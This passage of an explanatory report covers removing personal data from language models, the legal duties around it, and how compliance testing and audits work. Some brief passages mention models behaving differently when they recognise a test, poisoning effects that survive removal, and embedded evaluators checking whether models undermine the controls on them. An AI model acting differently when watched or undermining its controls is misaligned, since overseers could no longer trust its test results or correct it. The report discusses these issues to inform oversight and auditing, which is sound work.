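A removal method that works once may not work every month. Lee and colleagues made four successive removals from the same model, each covering 0.8 million tokens of news, and the model's other knowledge tended to decline with each one. In a single removal, a larger forget set also did more damage than a small one. When Jin and colleagues removed knowledge of several famous people at once, gradient ascent began to make the model collapse at 30 people. NPO could not complete the removals without harming other knowledge. Training the model to refuse was more stable, but it leaves the information in the weights.

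Grouping requests reduces the compute needed for retraining but makes the forget set for each removal larger. If Ms Adler's request arrives in March and another tenant's in May, the company has to either change the model a second time or go back to the original weights and use a longer forget set that covers both requests.

Some newer methods separate the requests from one another. O<sup>3</sup>, which Xu and colleagues also describe, adds a small removable set of weights for the requests and uses a detector to decide when to activate it. Without using any retained data, it preserved other abilities better than competing methods across three tasks and seven datasets. But the protection fails whenever the detector misses a relevant question, and the method adds storage and computation to the running system.

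### Uneven effects and computing costs

An average score can hide harm to particular groups of people, and none of the four benchmarks reports results by group. The clearest evidence concerns SISA, which trains separate models on separate shards of data. Lizzo and Heck cite a 2023 study which found that this can make language models less fair. One plausible cause is that dividing a small group's texts among shards leaves even fewer in each. The study also proposed corrections to the finished system that reduce bias while keeping the benefits of sharding. There is too little evidence to tell whether gradient ascent or NPO has similar effects, so a provider that uses either should compare its model's answers across groups before and after each removal.

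Computation is the one measure on which these methods clearly beat retraining, though the saving matters only if they do what the law requires. Lee and colleagues call the computation negligible by comparison. Ten passes over their news forget set take about 8 million tokens, while Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, or 250,000 times as many. Protecting other knowledge, defending against recovery and trying different settings until one works all add computation, but the total should still be far below that of a full pre-training run.

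### Skills that outlast the text

A model can keep what it learned from a forget set even after it can no longer reproduce any sentence from it. For example, the model trained without permission on another company's mathematics solutions might have improved its score on new problems from 60% to 70% because of them. If it still scores 70% once it can no longer reproduce the solutions, its provider has kept the benefit of the data.

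Yoon and colleagues call such skills derived capabilities. They argue for testing with new problems that require the skill, since questions from the forget set can't show whether it survives. The mathematics case is a thought experiment, and researchers have measured this kind of persistence much less often than the return of names and passages. The best evidence comes from data poisoning, where, according to a 2025 study that Yoon and colleagues cite, removal methods often failed to eliminate the behaviour the poisoning had caused, even when the forget set listed every planted document.

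Developers can remove a skill from a model in favourable conditions. Xu and colleagues describe one method, ToolDelete, which its developers tested on ToolAlpaca 7B, a model trained to use software tools. After they removed the model's ability to use 20% of the tools, its score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7. Its score with the remaining tools barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3, and its general score fell from 24.1 to 23.1. Removing the tools in several rounds worked nearly as well as removing them all at once.

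ToolAlpaca had learned its tools from demonstrations in a separate stage of training, so the developers could use a model without that training as a guide to how the changed model should respond. Most providers would lack such a guide, because a skill acquired in pre-training comes from many documents at once and there is usually no earlier version of the model that lacks only that skill.

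## What should be removed, who decides, and who else is affected?

Even with a perfect removal method, someone would have to decide what to remove. Ms Adler's eviction appears in one news article, but other websites may have repeated the story, and a model might infer it from details that nobody asked the company to delete. Removing more of this material would protect her better but also take more information away from other people.

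### A document, a fact or an inference

Ms Adler's request covers at least the article and its exact copies. She probably cares more about the fact of her eviction, which may also appear in a neighbour's forum post or a later report about her landlord. The widest reading of her request would also cover anything a model could infer. For example, a letting agent might paste in her rental history, which has a gap in 2016, and ask the model whether she was evicted.

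Bogen and colleagues give examples of why deleting data doesn't settle what a model may produce. A model retrained without someone's phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator, learned only from pictures whose owners had licensed them for reuse, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

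A model can infer facts about a person even after a developer removes that person's data. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one man's medical records but keeps those of similar patients. If a user enters some facts about him, such as his address, the model may correctly guess his illness. Users can also paste removed information back into a conversation, and the model can then reason about it as if the developer had never removed it.

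A wider deletion request also covers other people's data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether someone who wants her photographs deleted from a training set can also demand the deletion of family pictures, or pictures where she is only in the background. The Adler article raises the same problem if it also quotes a tenants' association and explains why the court sided with the landlord.

Better algorithms won't settle how much related information to remove. Yoon and colleagues point out that even with a method that maps how facts are connected, someone must choose how far to follow the connections, and they call such choices subjective. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats removing the whole concept of Harry Potter as a different research problem from removing the Harry Potter books.

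The reason for a request can help determine what to remove. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if a person objects only because nobody asked her permission, it may not matter that the model can still infer something about her from data that others agreed to share. They also distinguish an inference that a company has stored, which it can delete like any other record, from a model's ability to make one, which the company can only suppress. For Ms Adler, the company should delete the article and the copies it can find, and stop the chatbot from telling the story in answers about her. Trying to remove every clue would do a lot of damage for little extra protection.

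### Whether partial measures are worth having

Removing the article can help Ms Adler even if a model can still reconstruct the story, because the harm to her depends on how many people come across it and how easily. Without the removal, a landlord who typed her name into a chatbot before offering her a flat would have the story in seconds. Once it was removed, few landlords would assemble clues and press the chatbot for a guess, and those who did couldn't be sure the guess was right. If a filter stopped 95 out of 100 answers that would have mentioned the eviction, she would have a much better chance of finding somewhere to live.

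This reply is weaker for dangerous knowledge, where one person who gets past the safeguards may be enough to cause harm. Such knowledge is also harder to target for removal because, as Bogen and colleagues note, someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from school chemistry.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon, so they want judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. A company that removed the listed data and suppressed related outputs would not face a massive fine if the model still produced something similar. But "best efforts" could come to mean whatever is cheapest. A regulator could limit this risk by requiring the company to record where it searched, what it deleted and how often the information still appeared in tests.

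### Public figures and the historical record

Kolpakov, in *The AI right to unlearn*, describes the deeper purpose of the right to be forgotten as self-determination, a person's authority to decide when the past stops defining her. This fits Ms Adler well, but it fits her landlord less well if he has evicted 50 tenants in ten years and now wants the chatbot to forget the evictions. His next tenants and a journalist writing about the local housing market have good reason to know about them.

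Providers already weigh such claims. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, it considers the person's role in public life, the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information, the public interest in it, and the effect on the person. It gives extra weight to the privacy of people who were children at the time. No single factor decides the outcome. These factors would probably favour Ms Adler, since she is a private individual and the eviction was years ago. The article might become relevant again if she stood for mayor on a housing platform.

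Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025) warn in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* that companies could refuse removal requests with the excuse that training on personal data serves the public or that removal would infringe freedom of expression. Free expression is a good reason for a chatbot to discuss a politician's record, but that doesn't mean the provider needs every private person's history. The company should have to explain what the public would lose if it removed the specific information in the request.

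### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not print the name "David Mayer". In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chatbot gave an error message and ended the conversation if the user's text included the name. It did the same when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* listed five others: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

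Some of these people had complained. Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had been arrested for bribery. Turley, a law professor, had written about an invented accusation of sexual harassment. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how people can make OpenAI delete their data under the GDPR. But Zittrain, another law professor, said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and Turley told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him.

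Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer the block was for. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who had died in 2023 at 94. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* reports that he dealt with frozen payments and disrupted travel in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether he was the reason. It said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and it removed the block on that name within days.

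The case shows how much a crude block harms other people. Anyone else called David Mayer couldn't use ChatGPT to write a job application with his name in it, and if a student had pasted in a reading list with the professor's books, the conversation would have ended. The block could also harm the people it was meant to protect. Turley called it "chilling" for academics to be falsely accused and "then effectively erased". A correction would have served him better, because removing his name does not rebut the accusation.

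Techdirt suggests that blocking a name may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it for any of the names. If so, a provider acting alone will probably sometimes remove too much, because it sees the risk of a lawsuit but not the harm to other people with the same name.

A better filter would use context. It could stop the chatbot from connecting Ms Adler with the 2016 eviction but still let it discuss other people with her name, or the eviction case without naming her. The filter would make some mistakes, so users should be able to report them. The provider should also tell users when a privacy block caused a refusal, without repeating the information it is hiding.

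### Who should judge a request?

Search engines offer a precedent. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to stop listing certain links in the results for their name. The search engine decides first, and a person whose request fails can go to a data protection authority or a court. The web page stays online and people can still find it with other search terms, so this measure is much narrower than banning a name from every conversation with a language model.

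Bogen and colleagues explain that the court also limited delisting geographically. In 2019 it ruled that Google had to delist results on the versions of its search engine for all EU member states, but not on every version worldwide. Google also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in those states from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete anything from its underlying storage. A chatbot provider can take the same approach with filters that differ by country.

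The comparison with search engines has limits. A search engine points to an article that someone else wrote, and the reader can check it. A chatbot may combine several sources without showing them, or invent the claim. If the chatbot found the article through a search tool, hiding the link is close to delisting. If the story came from the model's weights, there is no link to hide, and the provider has to recognise the story however the chatbot words it.

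It makes sense for the provider to decide on removal requests first, because it can act fastest and knows its own system. But it has a financial interest in the outcome and may know little about the facts. OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and relies on the evidence that people send. It asks for links to the relevant chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. Even a successful request only stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses.

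A regulator has no stake in the provider's costs, can demand internal documents, and costs the person little or nothing to use. But it may be slow. The Irish authority was still handling the Austrian complaint about a wrong date of birth almost a year after noyb filed it. Courts can hear both sides and give reasons that others can follow, but few tenants can afford a lawsuit over one chatbot answer. Regulators and courts also mostly hear from people whose requests failed, so a provider that removes too much may go unchallenged.

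The provider should probably decide routine cases by published criteria, with a quick appeal to the regulator, while courts decide the difficult conflicts between privacy and free expression. Publishers, readers and people who share the requester's name should also be able to appeal against a removal. If the provider regularly published how many requests it granted and why, outsiders could better judge whether it was removing too much or too little.

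### When a court orders a company to keep the data

OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing the company for copyright infringement, argued that these deletions could destroy evidence of what ChatGPT had copied. In January 2025 a New York court refused to order OpenAI to keep all the conversations. But it asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the ones users wanted to delete, according to Law360's *OpenAI*.

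The court changed its position in May, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and many businesses that use its models in their own software.

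OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive". Wang replied at a hearing that it was temporary and that nobody would make the data public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete their conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. He may be right about a few users, but the order also preserved the deleted conversations of people who had asked about an illness or a divorce.

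The two sides eventually agreed to narrower preservation requirements. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

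For more than four months, OpenAI was under an order to keep conversations that European users had a right to have erased. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state, so an American order does not qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims might have covered some of the logs, but it is harder to see how it could have covered every deleted conversation. OpenAI said it had to follow the law, but did not say whether the order violated the GDPR.

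Privacy can also be a convenient argument for a defendant. When OpenAI later resisted an order to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, the lecturer Ryan Kriger said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and hiding tools that could search its training data for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The court had still not ruled on the main copyright question in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

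The tenancy company could face the same conflict over its model. If Ms Adler sued for damages, the old weights and chat logs might be her best evidence that the chatbot had told her story. The company could store a copy securely for the lawsuit and remove the story from the version that tenants use. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, recommend building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company with such controls can offer a court to preserve only some of its data instead of all of it.

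### When removal makes a model less accurate or fair

A provider also has duties to the people who rely on its model. Grasshoff and colleagues note that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, and removal can reduce accuracy. They consider it unclear how far a controller can refuse a valid request because honouring it would ruin the model. If removal affects some groups more than others, it may also conflict with the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy.

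Removal can make a model unfair even if it works perfectly, because the people who ask for it are not a random sample. Suppose a housing charity predicts who will need help using a model trained on 1,000 tenancy records, 100 of which ended in eviction. If 50 of the evicted tenants have their records erased, the eviction rate in the data falls from 10% to about 5%. The model may then underestimate the risk for people in the same position. The charity shouldn't refuse the requests for this reason, but it should check the model's predictions afterwards and correct them, for instance with anonymous statistics.

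Removing data can expose the person who asked for it. Grasshoff and colleagues cite research in which attackers queried a model before and after a removal and used the differences to reconstruct the removed data. Handling several requests in one update might make it harder to link a change to one person, but the people who made the requests would have to wait longer.

### Models in the dark

Suppose the tenancy company now licenses its model to a firm that makes software for property managers. The software firm fine-tunes the model on maintenance requests and supplies its version to an estate agency, which trains it further on its own letters. All three versions may contain Ms Adler's story. Grasshoff and colleagues call derived models "models in the dark" when nobody can properly trace them.

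Firms in these chains typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers. The tenancy company may never have heard of the estate agency. If Ms Adler applies for a flat and the agency's chatbot mentions her eviction, she has no way of knowing that the tenancy company trained the original model. She can send her request to the agency, but the agency doesn't have the training data and can't retrain the original model.

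A request to the tenancy company would work better, though not automatically. Article 19 of the GDPR would normally oblige the company to tell the software firm about the erasure. The CNIL would also expect the company to send an updated model and, if necessary, require the software firm by contract to use it. But the software firm made its version by fine-tuning the old weights, so it would have to repeat that work on the new ones, and then the agency would have to do the same. If either of them did nothing, its model could still contain the story.

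These duties depend on how the provider distributes the model. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers has to update only those servers, while one that publishes the weights has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that there is no comparable duty for corrections. If a published model falsely describes a man as a murderer and he asks for a correction, he may therefore get less help reaching the model's other users than a woman who asks for a true story about her to be erased.

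### Open weights and continual updates

A provider that publishes a model's weights also loses its easiest remedy, filtering. Filters are part of the software around the model, so each developer who downloads the model has to add their own. Meta's Llama models had been downloaded over a billion times by March 2025, and contacting everyone with a copy would be nearly impossible. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does. But the files are very large, and nobody could force users to install the new version.

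Open weights also have a privacy benefit, since outsiders can examine them. Cooper and colleagues could measure Llama's memorisation of a novel because Meta had published the weights. Not every open model should therefore be treated as a threat to privacy. A sensible compromise is to require providers to clean the training data more carefully before they publish weights, because they will have little control over the model afterwards.

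Models that keep learning raise a similar problem within one company. Suppose the tenancy company updates its model every week and the Adler article enters the training data in week 10. If she objects in week 30, all 21 versions from week 10 onwards may be influenced by it. To remove the article's influence exactly, the company would have to return to the week 9 version and repeat every later update without the article. If it changed only the latest version, customers using older ones might still receive the story.

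Updating a model can't delete copies of answers it has already given. Higa and colleagues point out that a company probably could not trace every answer based on someone's data and persuade its recipient to delete it. Removing the data can stop new disclosures, but a landlord who read an answer last month may still remember it.

### Who should pay?

Ms Adler should not have to pay, and the GDPR generally makes such requests free. The firm that chose the training data is the strongest candidate to pay, because it could have left the article out and it profits from the model. Paying for removal would also give it a reason to collect less personal data. Downstream firms profit too, so they could reasonably pay to install updates and run filters. Grasshoff and colleagues add that a downstream firm might sometimes carry out the removal more effectively, for example if the original developer lacks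 the resources. The developer could still be required to contribute to the cost. A public fund might help when the developer has gone bankrupt, but using one routinely would make taxpayers cover the costs of careless data collection.

There is little direct evidence on whether these duties favour large firms, but a rough calculation suggests they can. If the tenancy company has annual revenue of €4 million, a €2 million training run would cost half of it. A provider with annual revenue of €10 billion could spend €200 million on a run, which is only 2% of its revenue. It also trains new models regularly, so it can leave Ms Adler's article out of the next one. Its lawyers and reviewers can handle thousands of requests with the same procedures, and it may have enough bargaining power to pass the costs to its customers by contract.

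A large provider usually holds data on far more people than a small one and will receive more removal requests. A small firm that rents access to someone else's model may have nothing to retrain. Compliance is probably hardest for firms in between, which hold their own copy of a model but lack the data and money to rebuild it.

Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, since an eviction story can keep someone from getting a flat whatever the size of the company that revealed it. Regulators could instead give small firms more time to replace a model, provided the firms block the story in the meantime, and require developers to supply their customers with corrected versions at no extra charge. The estate agency would still have to install the new model and redo its own fine-tuning, but it wouldn't have to pay for a replacement needed because the original developer trained on the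 article.

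## Can testing show that a model meets a legal requirement?

To test whether a language model complies with a law, someone first has to turn the law's words into something measurable. The law rarely specifies how to do this, so two competent testers could check the tenancy chatbot against the same article and reach different conclusions.

### From one duty to a score

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues had already created a test for this duty in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), as part of a set of tests that covers much of the Act.

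The Act makes the provider responsible for informing people that they are talking to an AI, which the tenancy company could do with a notice above the chat window. But Guldimann and colleagues test models separately from the products built on them, so they chose to measure whether a model denies being human when asked. A chatbot that fails this test could still arguably meet the duty by showing a clear notice. Without a notice, users who never ask would remain uninformed even if the chatbot passed.

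Next they generated, as prompts, 74 scenarios with yes/no questions, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading. Real users may raise the matter less directly. For example, a tenant who asks the chatbot how many years it has practised law probably believes it is a person, and yes/no questions don't test how it would answer her.

The score is the share of scenarios in which the model denies being human. Every wrong answer lowers it by the same amount, whether the model went along with an obvious joke or misled a worried tenant.

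Someone must then decide which score is good enough. COMPL-AI has no pass mark, because Guldimann and colleagues say they cannot turn scores into compliance verdicts until official standards exist. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas that uses COMPL-AI's list of requirements and sorts scores into bands, with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70. They call these boundaries policy choices rather than properties of the Act. A model that claimed to be human in a quarter of the tests would score 0.75 and fall in the best band, although nothing in Article 50(1) allows a provider to mislead a quarter of its users.

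Despite such caveats, people present these scores as legal findings. INSAIT's *Serious Compliance Gaps in Distilled DeepSeek Models* described COMPL-AI results as "significant compliance gaps" under the AI Act.

### What the scores leave out

COMPL-AI lists 18 technical requirements but has benchmarks for only 12. Guldimann and colleagues found no suitable test for whether a model's answers can be explained, or for how easily people can correct or reverse its results. They also couldn't examine the training data, because providers had not released it.

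Some existing benchmarks detect very little. All 12 models in the 2024 study got a perfect score for protecting personal data, because the test could not detect memorisation in any of them. Without the training data, the researchers had to guess which people's details a model might have memorised. Llama 3 70B scored 0.99 for privacy and data governance, a category that includes copyright, but Cooper and colleagues later got its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel.

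An average score can hide complete failure on one requirement. Guldimann and colleagues average their scores because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. None of the 12 models put machine-readable marks on its text, so all scored zero on that requirement, yet GPT-4 Turbo still got 0.71 for transparency and 0.84 overall. The duty to mark text had not begun in 2024, but a provider that ignored it now would be in breach however well its model did on the other requirements.

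VERA combines four requirements into one overall score out of 100. Resistance to attacks counts for 35%, avoiding toxic content for 25%, and privacy and robustness for 20% each. Quériaux and colleagues tried it on four small open-weight models, and none reached the top band, which starts at 70. The last column below shows the results with equal weights.

| Model | Resistance to attacks | Avoiding toxic content | Privacy | Robustness | VERA's overall score | Score with equal weights |
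|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 67.0 | 70.6 |

Three of the four models would have reached the top band, and Mistral would have dropped from first place to third. The AI Act does not specify which weights to use.

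The privacy and robustness scores are identical for all four models because they didn't really measure the models. The privacy check scanned 230 invented bank documents. The robustness check used a simpler substitute because the software running the models did not supply token probabilities. These two scores contribute about 35 points to each model's total. Quériaux and colleagues disclose this. Before VERA began labeling substitutes, a reviewer at the bank mistook one for a proper measurement.

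The dashboard does make results easier to read. In a trial with ten people, participants correctly answered 42 of 60 questions about the results with VERA, compared with 27 with the raw files. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, so the trial shows little about how well the dashboard would work for the compliance staff the bank built it for. The trial also measured how well people read the scores, not whether the scores are good evidence of compliance.

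### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a provider draws 3,000 uses of its chatbot at random, checks them all and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is *p*, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. Setting it to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001.

A chatbot that broke the law in 0.1% of uses would therefore still pass about one time in twenty. If a chatbot passes, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Over 100 million uses, there could still be up to about 100,000 violations.

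If a test of *n* random uses finds no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 100 violations in 100 million uses, the provider would need to test about 3 million uses and find no violations. Even if they were random samples of real use and showed no violations, the 150 samples per benchmark in VERA's trial would leave a limit of 2%, and COMPL-AI's 74 scenarios a limit of 4%. In one review at BNP Paribas, a score of 0.50 for admitting to being an AI was based on ten responses. If five of the ten were correct, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

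A provider can also repeat a test until its model passes. China's refusal test, for example, uses at least 300 questions and requires the model to refuse at least 95% of them. A model that answers 7% of such questions should fail, but it would pass a 300-question test by luck about one time in ten. With ten fresh sets of questions, it would have about a two-thirds chance of passing at least once. An auditor therefore needs to know how many tests the provider ran, as well as the result it submitted.

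Whether 100,000 possible violations are too many depends on the rule. A company can meet a duty to take reasonable safeguards despite rare failures, but a single leak of someone's medical records harms that person. Testing can show that a violation is possible much more easily than it can rule one out. If the tenancy chatbot outputs Ms Adler's story once, the company can no longer claim that it never does.

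### Why test questions are rarely a random sample

The 0.1% limit applies only if the tested uses are a random sample of real ones. Outside testers can rarely draw such a sample, because the provider holds the conversation logs and privacy law restricts sharing them. Testers usually write their own questions or use published ones, which may also be in the model's training data.

Adding more questions doesn't correct a biased selection. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's uses are in Turkish, and it answers 10% of those unlawfully. That alone produces 100,000 violations in 100 million uses, and a test written entirely in German would find none of them, however long it was. A large test can also mislead if its questions resemble one another. If a tester creates 3,000 prompts by putting 100 names into each of 30 templates, the tester may learn little more than from 30 independent questions. The upper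 limit on the violation rate would then be nearly 10%, even if the test found no violations.

Some users look for weaknesses and share the prompts that work. Testers can imitate them with deliberately difficult questions, which are better than ordinary questions at finding violations but can't show how often violations happen in ordinary use. A provider should therefore test with both kinds of question and report the results separately. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the limits of outside testing.

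### Can language models do the judging?

Assessing an AI system's compliance by hand can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). *AIReg-Bench* tested whether language models could do some of this work under the AI Act.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, such as tools for credit scoring, hiring and dispatching emergency services. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, such as the article on risk management or human oversight. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Three people from a group of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

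The experts agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On one credit-scoring system, one expert gave the lowest possible rating and the other two gave the highest.

Ten models then did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the experts' median. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with an agreement of 0.863, and was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 0.624 and was much too lenient. It rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did, and only 2% as less compliant. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient, but its ratings matched the experts' less closely on every other measure.

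Gemini's agreement with the experts can't be compared directly with their agreement with each other, because the two figures are different statistics and the median of three ratings is steadier than any one person's. Models released since 2025 may match the median more closely, but that won't settle cases where competent lawyers disagree about what the law requires. When the experts rated the excerpts, courts had not yet interpreted the Act and the technical standards were unfinished.

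The models also judged only documents, and a provider could describe excellent human oversight without practising it. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could word their documentation so that a model judges it compliant. A high agreement score also does not show that a model would change its verdict if the rule changed.

### Turning rules into program code

Another approach uses a language model to translate the law into a program, so that people can inspect each step of the reasoning. In *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes code for each provision that sets out when the provision applies, what counts as compliance and how it affects other provisions. A verifier scores the code and sends it back for correction, up to ten times. For each case, the system turns the provision's conditions into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A small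 model, Qwen2.5 7B, answers the questions from the case description, and the code works out the verdict.

In one South Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images in June 2020 but didn't disclose the details until October 2021. A language model working without Code-as-Auditor's code found no violation, because the agency had published the details. Code-as-Auditor checked the timing separately and found the violation.

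The table below compares F1 scores, out of 100, for methods that all used the same small model to judge the cases.

| Law | Code-as-Auditor | Best competing method | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 90.7 | 87.6 | 46.0 |
| GDPR | 61.2 | 57.8 | 43.5 |
| South Korea's privacy act | 55.3 | 43.0 | 29.4 |

The South Korean cases are probably the most realistic, since they come from 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator. Code-as-Auditor found 80% of the violations in them. Combined with its F1 score of 55.3, this implies that only about 42% of the violations it reported were real. That may be good enough to select cases for a lawyer to check, but not to decide whom to fine.

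With this method, the small model slightly outperformed leading general models used alone. On American telemarketing rules, it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 44.6% without the method and 90.7% for GPT-5. On tax rules, it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 40.3% without the method and 81.3% for GPT-5 Mini, the best of the general models.

Code is easier to update when the law changes, because a provider could in principle regenerate only the code for the amended provisions. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't guarantee that the code means the same as the statute. Their system also defaults to finding no violation when the case description lacks the necessary evidence. This default is a poor fit for the GDPR, which requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, and a company could benefit from keeping few records.

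### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

AIReg-Bench and Code-as-Auditor both work from written descriptions, so their verdicts can be no better than those descriptions. To check the descriptions, auditors need access to the model or the company, and what they can conclude depends on the kind of access.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
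| Black-box access | That particular violations occur, and how often they occur on the auditor's own questions | What the weights contain, and how the system answers other questions |
| Weights | How probable the model finds any given text, and how it behaves without the provider's filters | Where the training text came from, and how well the filters work in the deployed system |
| Training data | Whether the data include a particular work or person, and whether the provider respected objections | What the model learned from the data, and whether the provider supplied all of it |
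| Internal records and staff | Whether the provider assessed risks, reported incidents and answered requests on time | Whether the records are complete and the staff candid |

An auditor with black-box access can check whether the tenancy chatbot discloses that it is an AI. The auditor needs more access to find out whether Ms Adler's article is memorised in the model's weights. To learn whether the company answered her within a month, the auditor needs the company's records, and the weights wouldn't help. The European Commission can demand every kind of access in this table from providers of general-purpose models, but independent researchers usually get only black-box access, plus the weights of models that anyone can download.

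Some companies voluntarily give outside evaluators more evidence. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers of the public report had less evidence than METR did.

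### Why providers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of how it trains its models, is commercially sensitive. Companies also have reasons to limit auditors' access to weights and data. Someone who stole the weights from an auditor's computer would have the whole model, and training data and conversation logs contain personal data about people who never agreed to an audit.

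These are good reasons not to publish the material, but weaker reasons to refuse access to a vetted auditor who works on the provider's premises and cannot take copies away. Providers are less likely to mention that an auditor with more access will probably find more violations, which gives them another reason to keep the material secret.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders who examine only the finished model start too late. Some serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally before releasing it, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. According to Apollo Research, the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and no test of the final version could have caught it.

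### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

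OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors, each with a more limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

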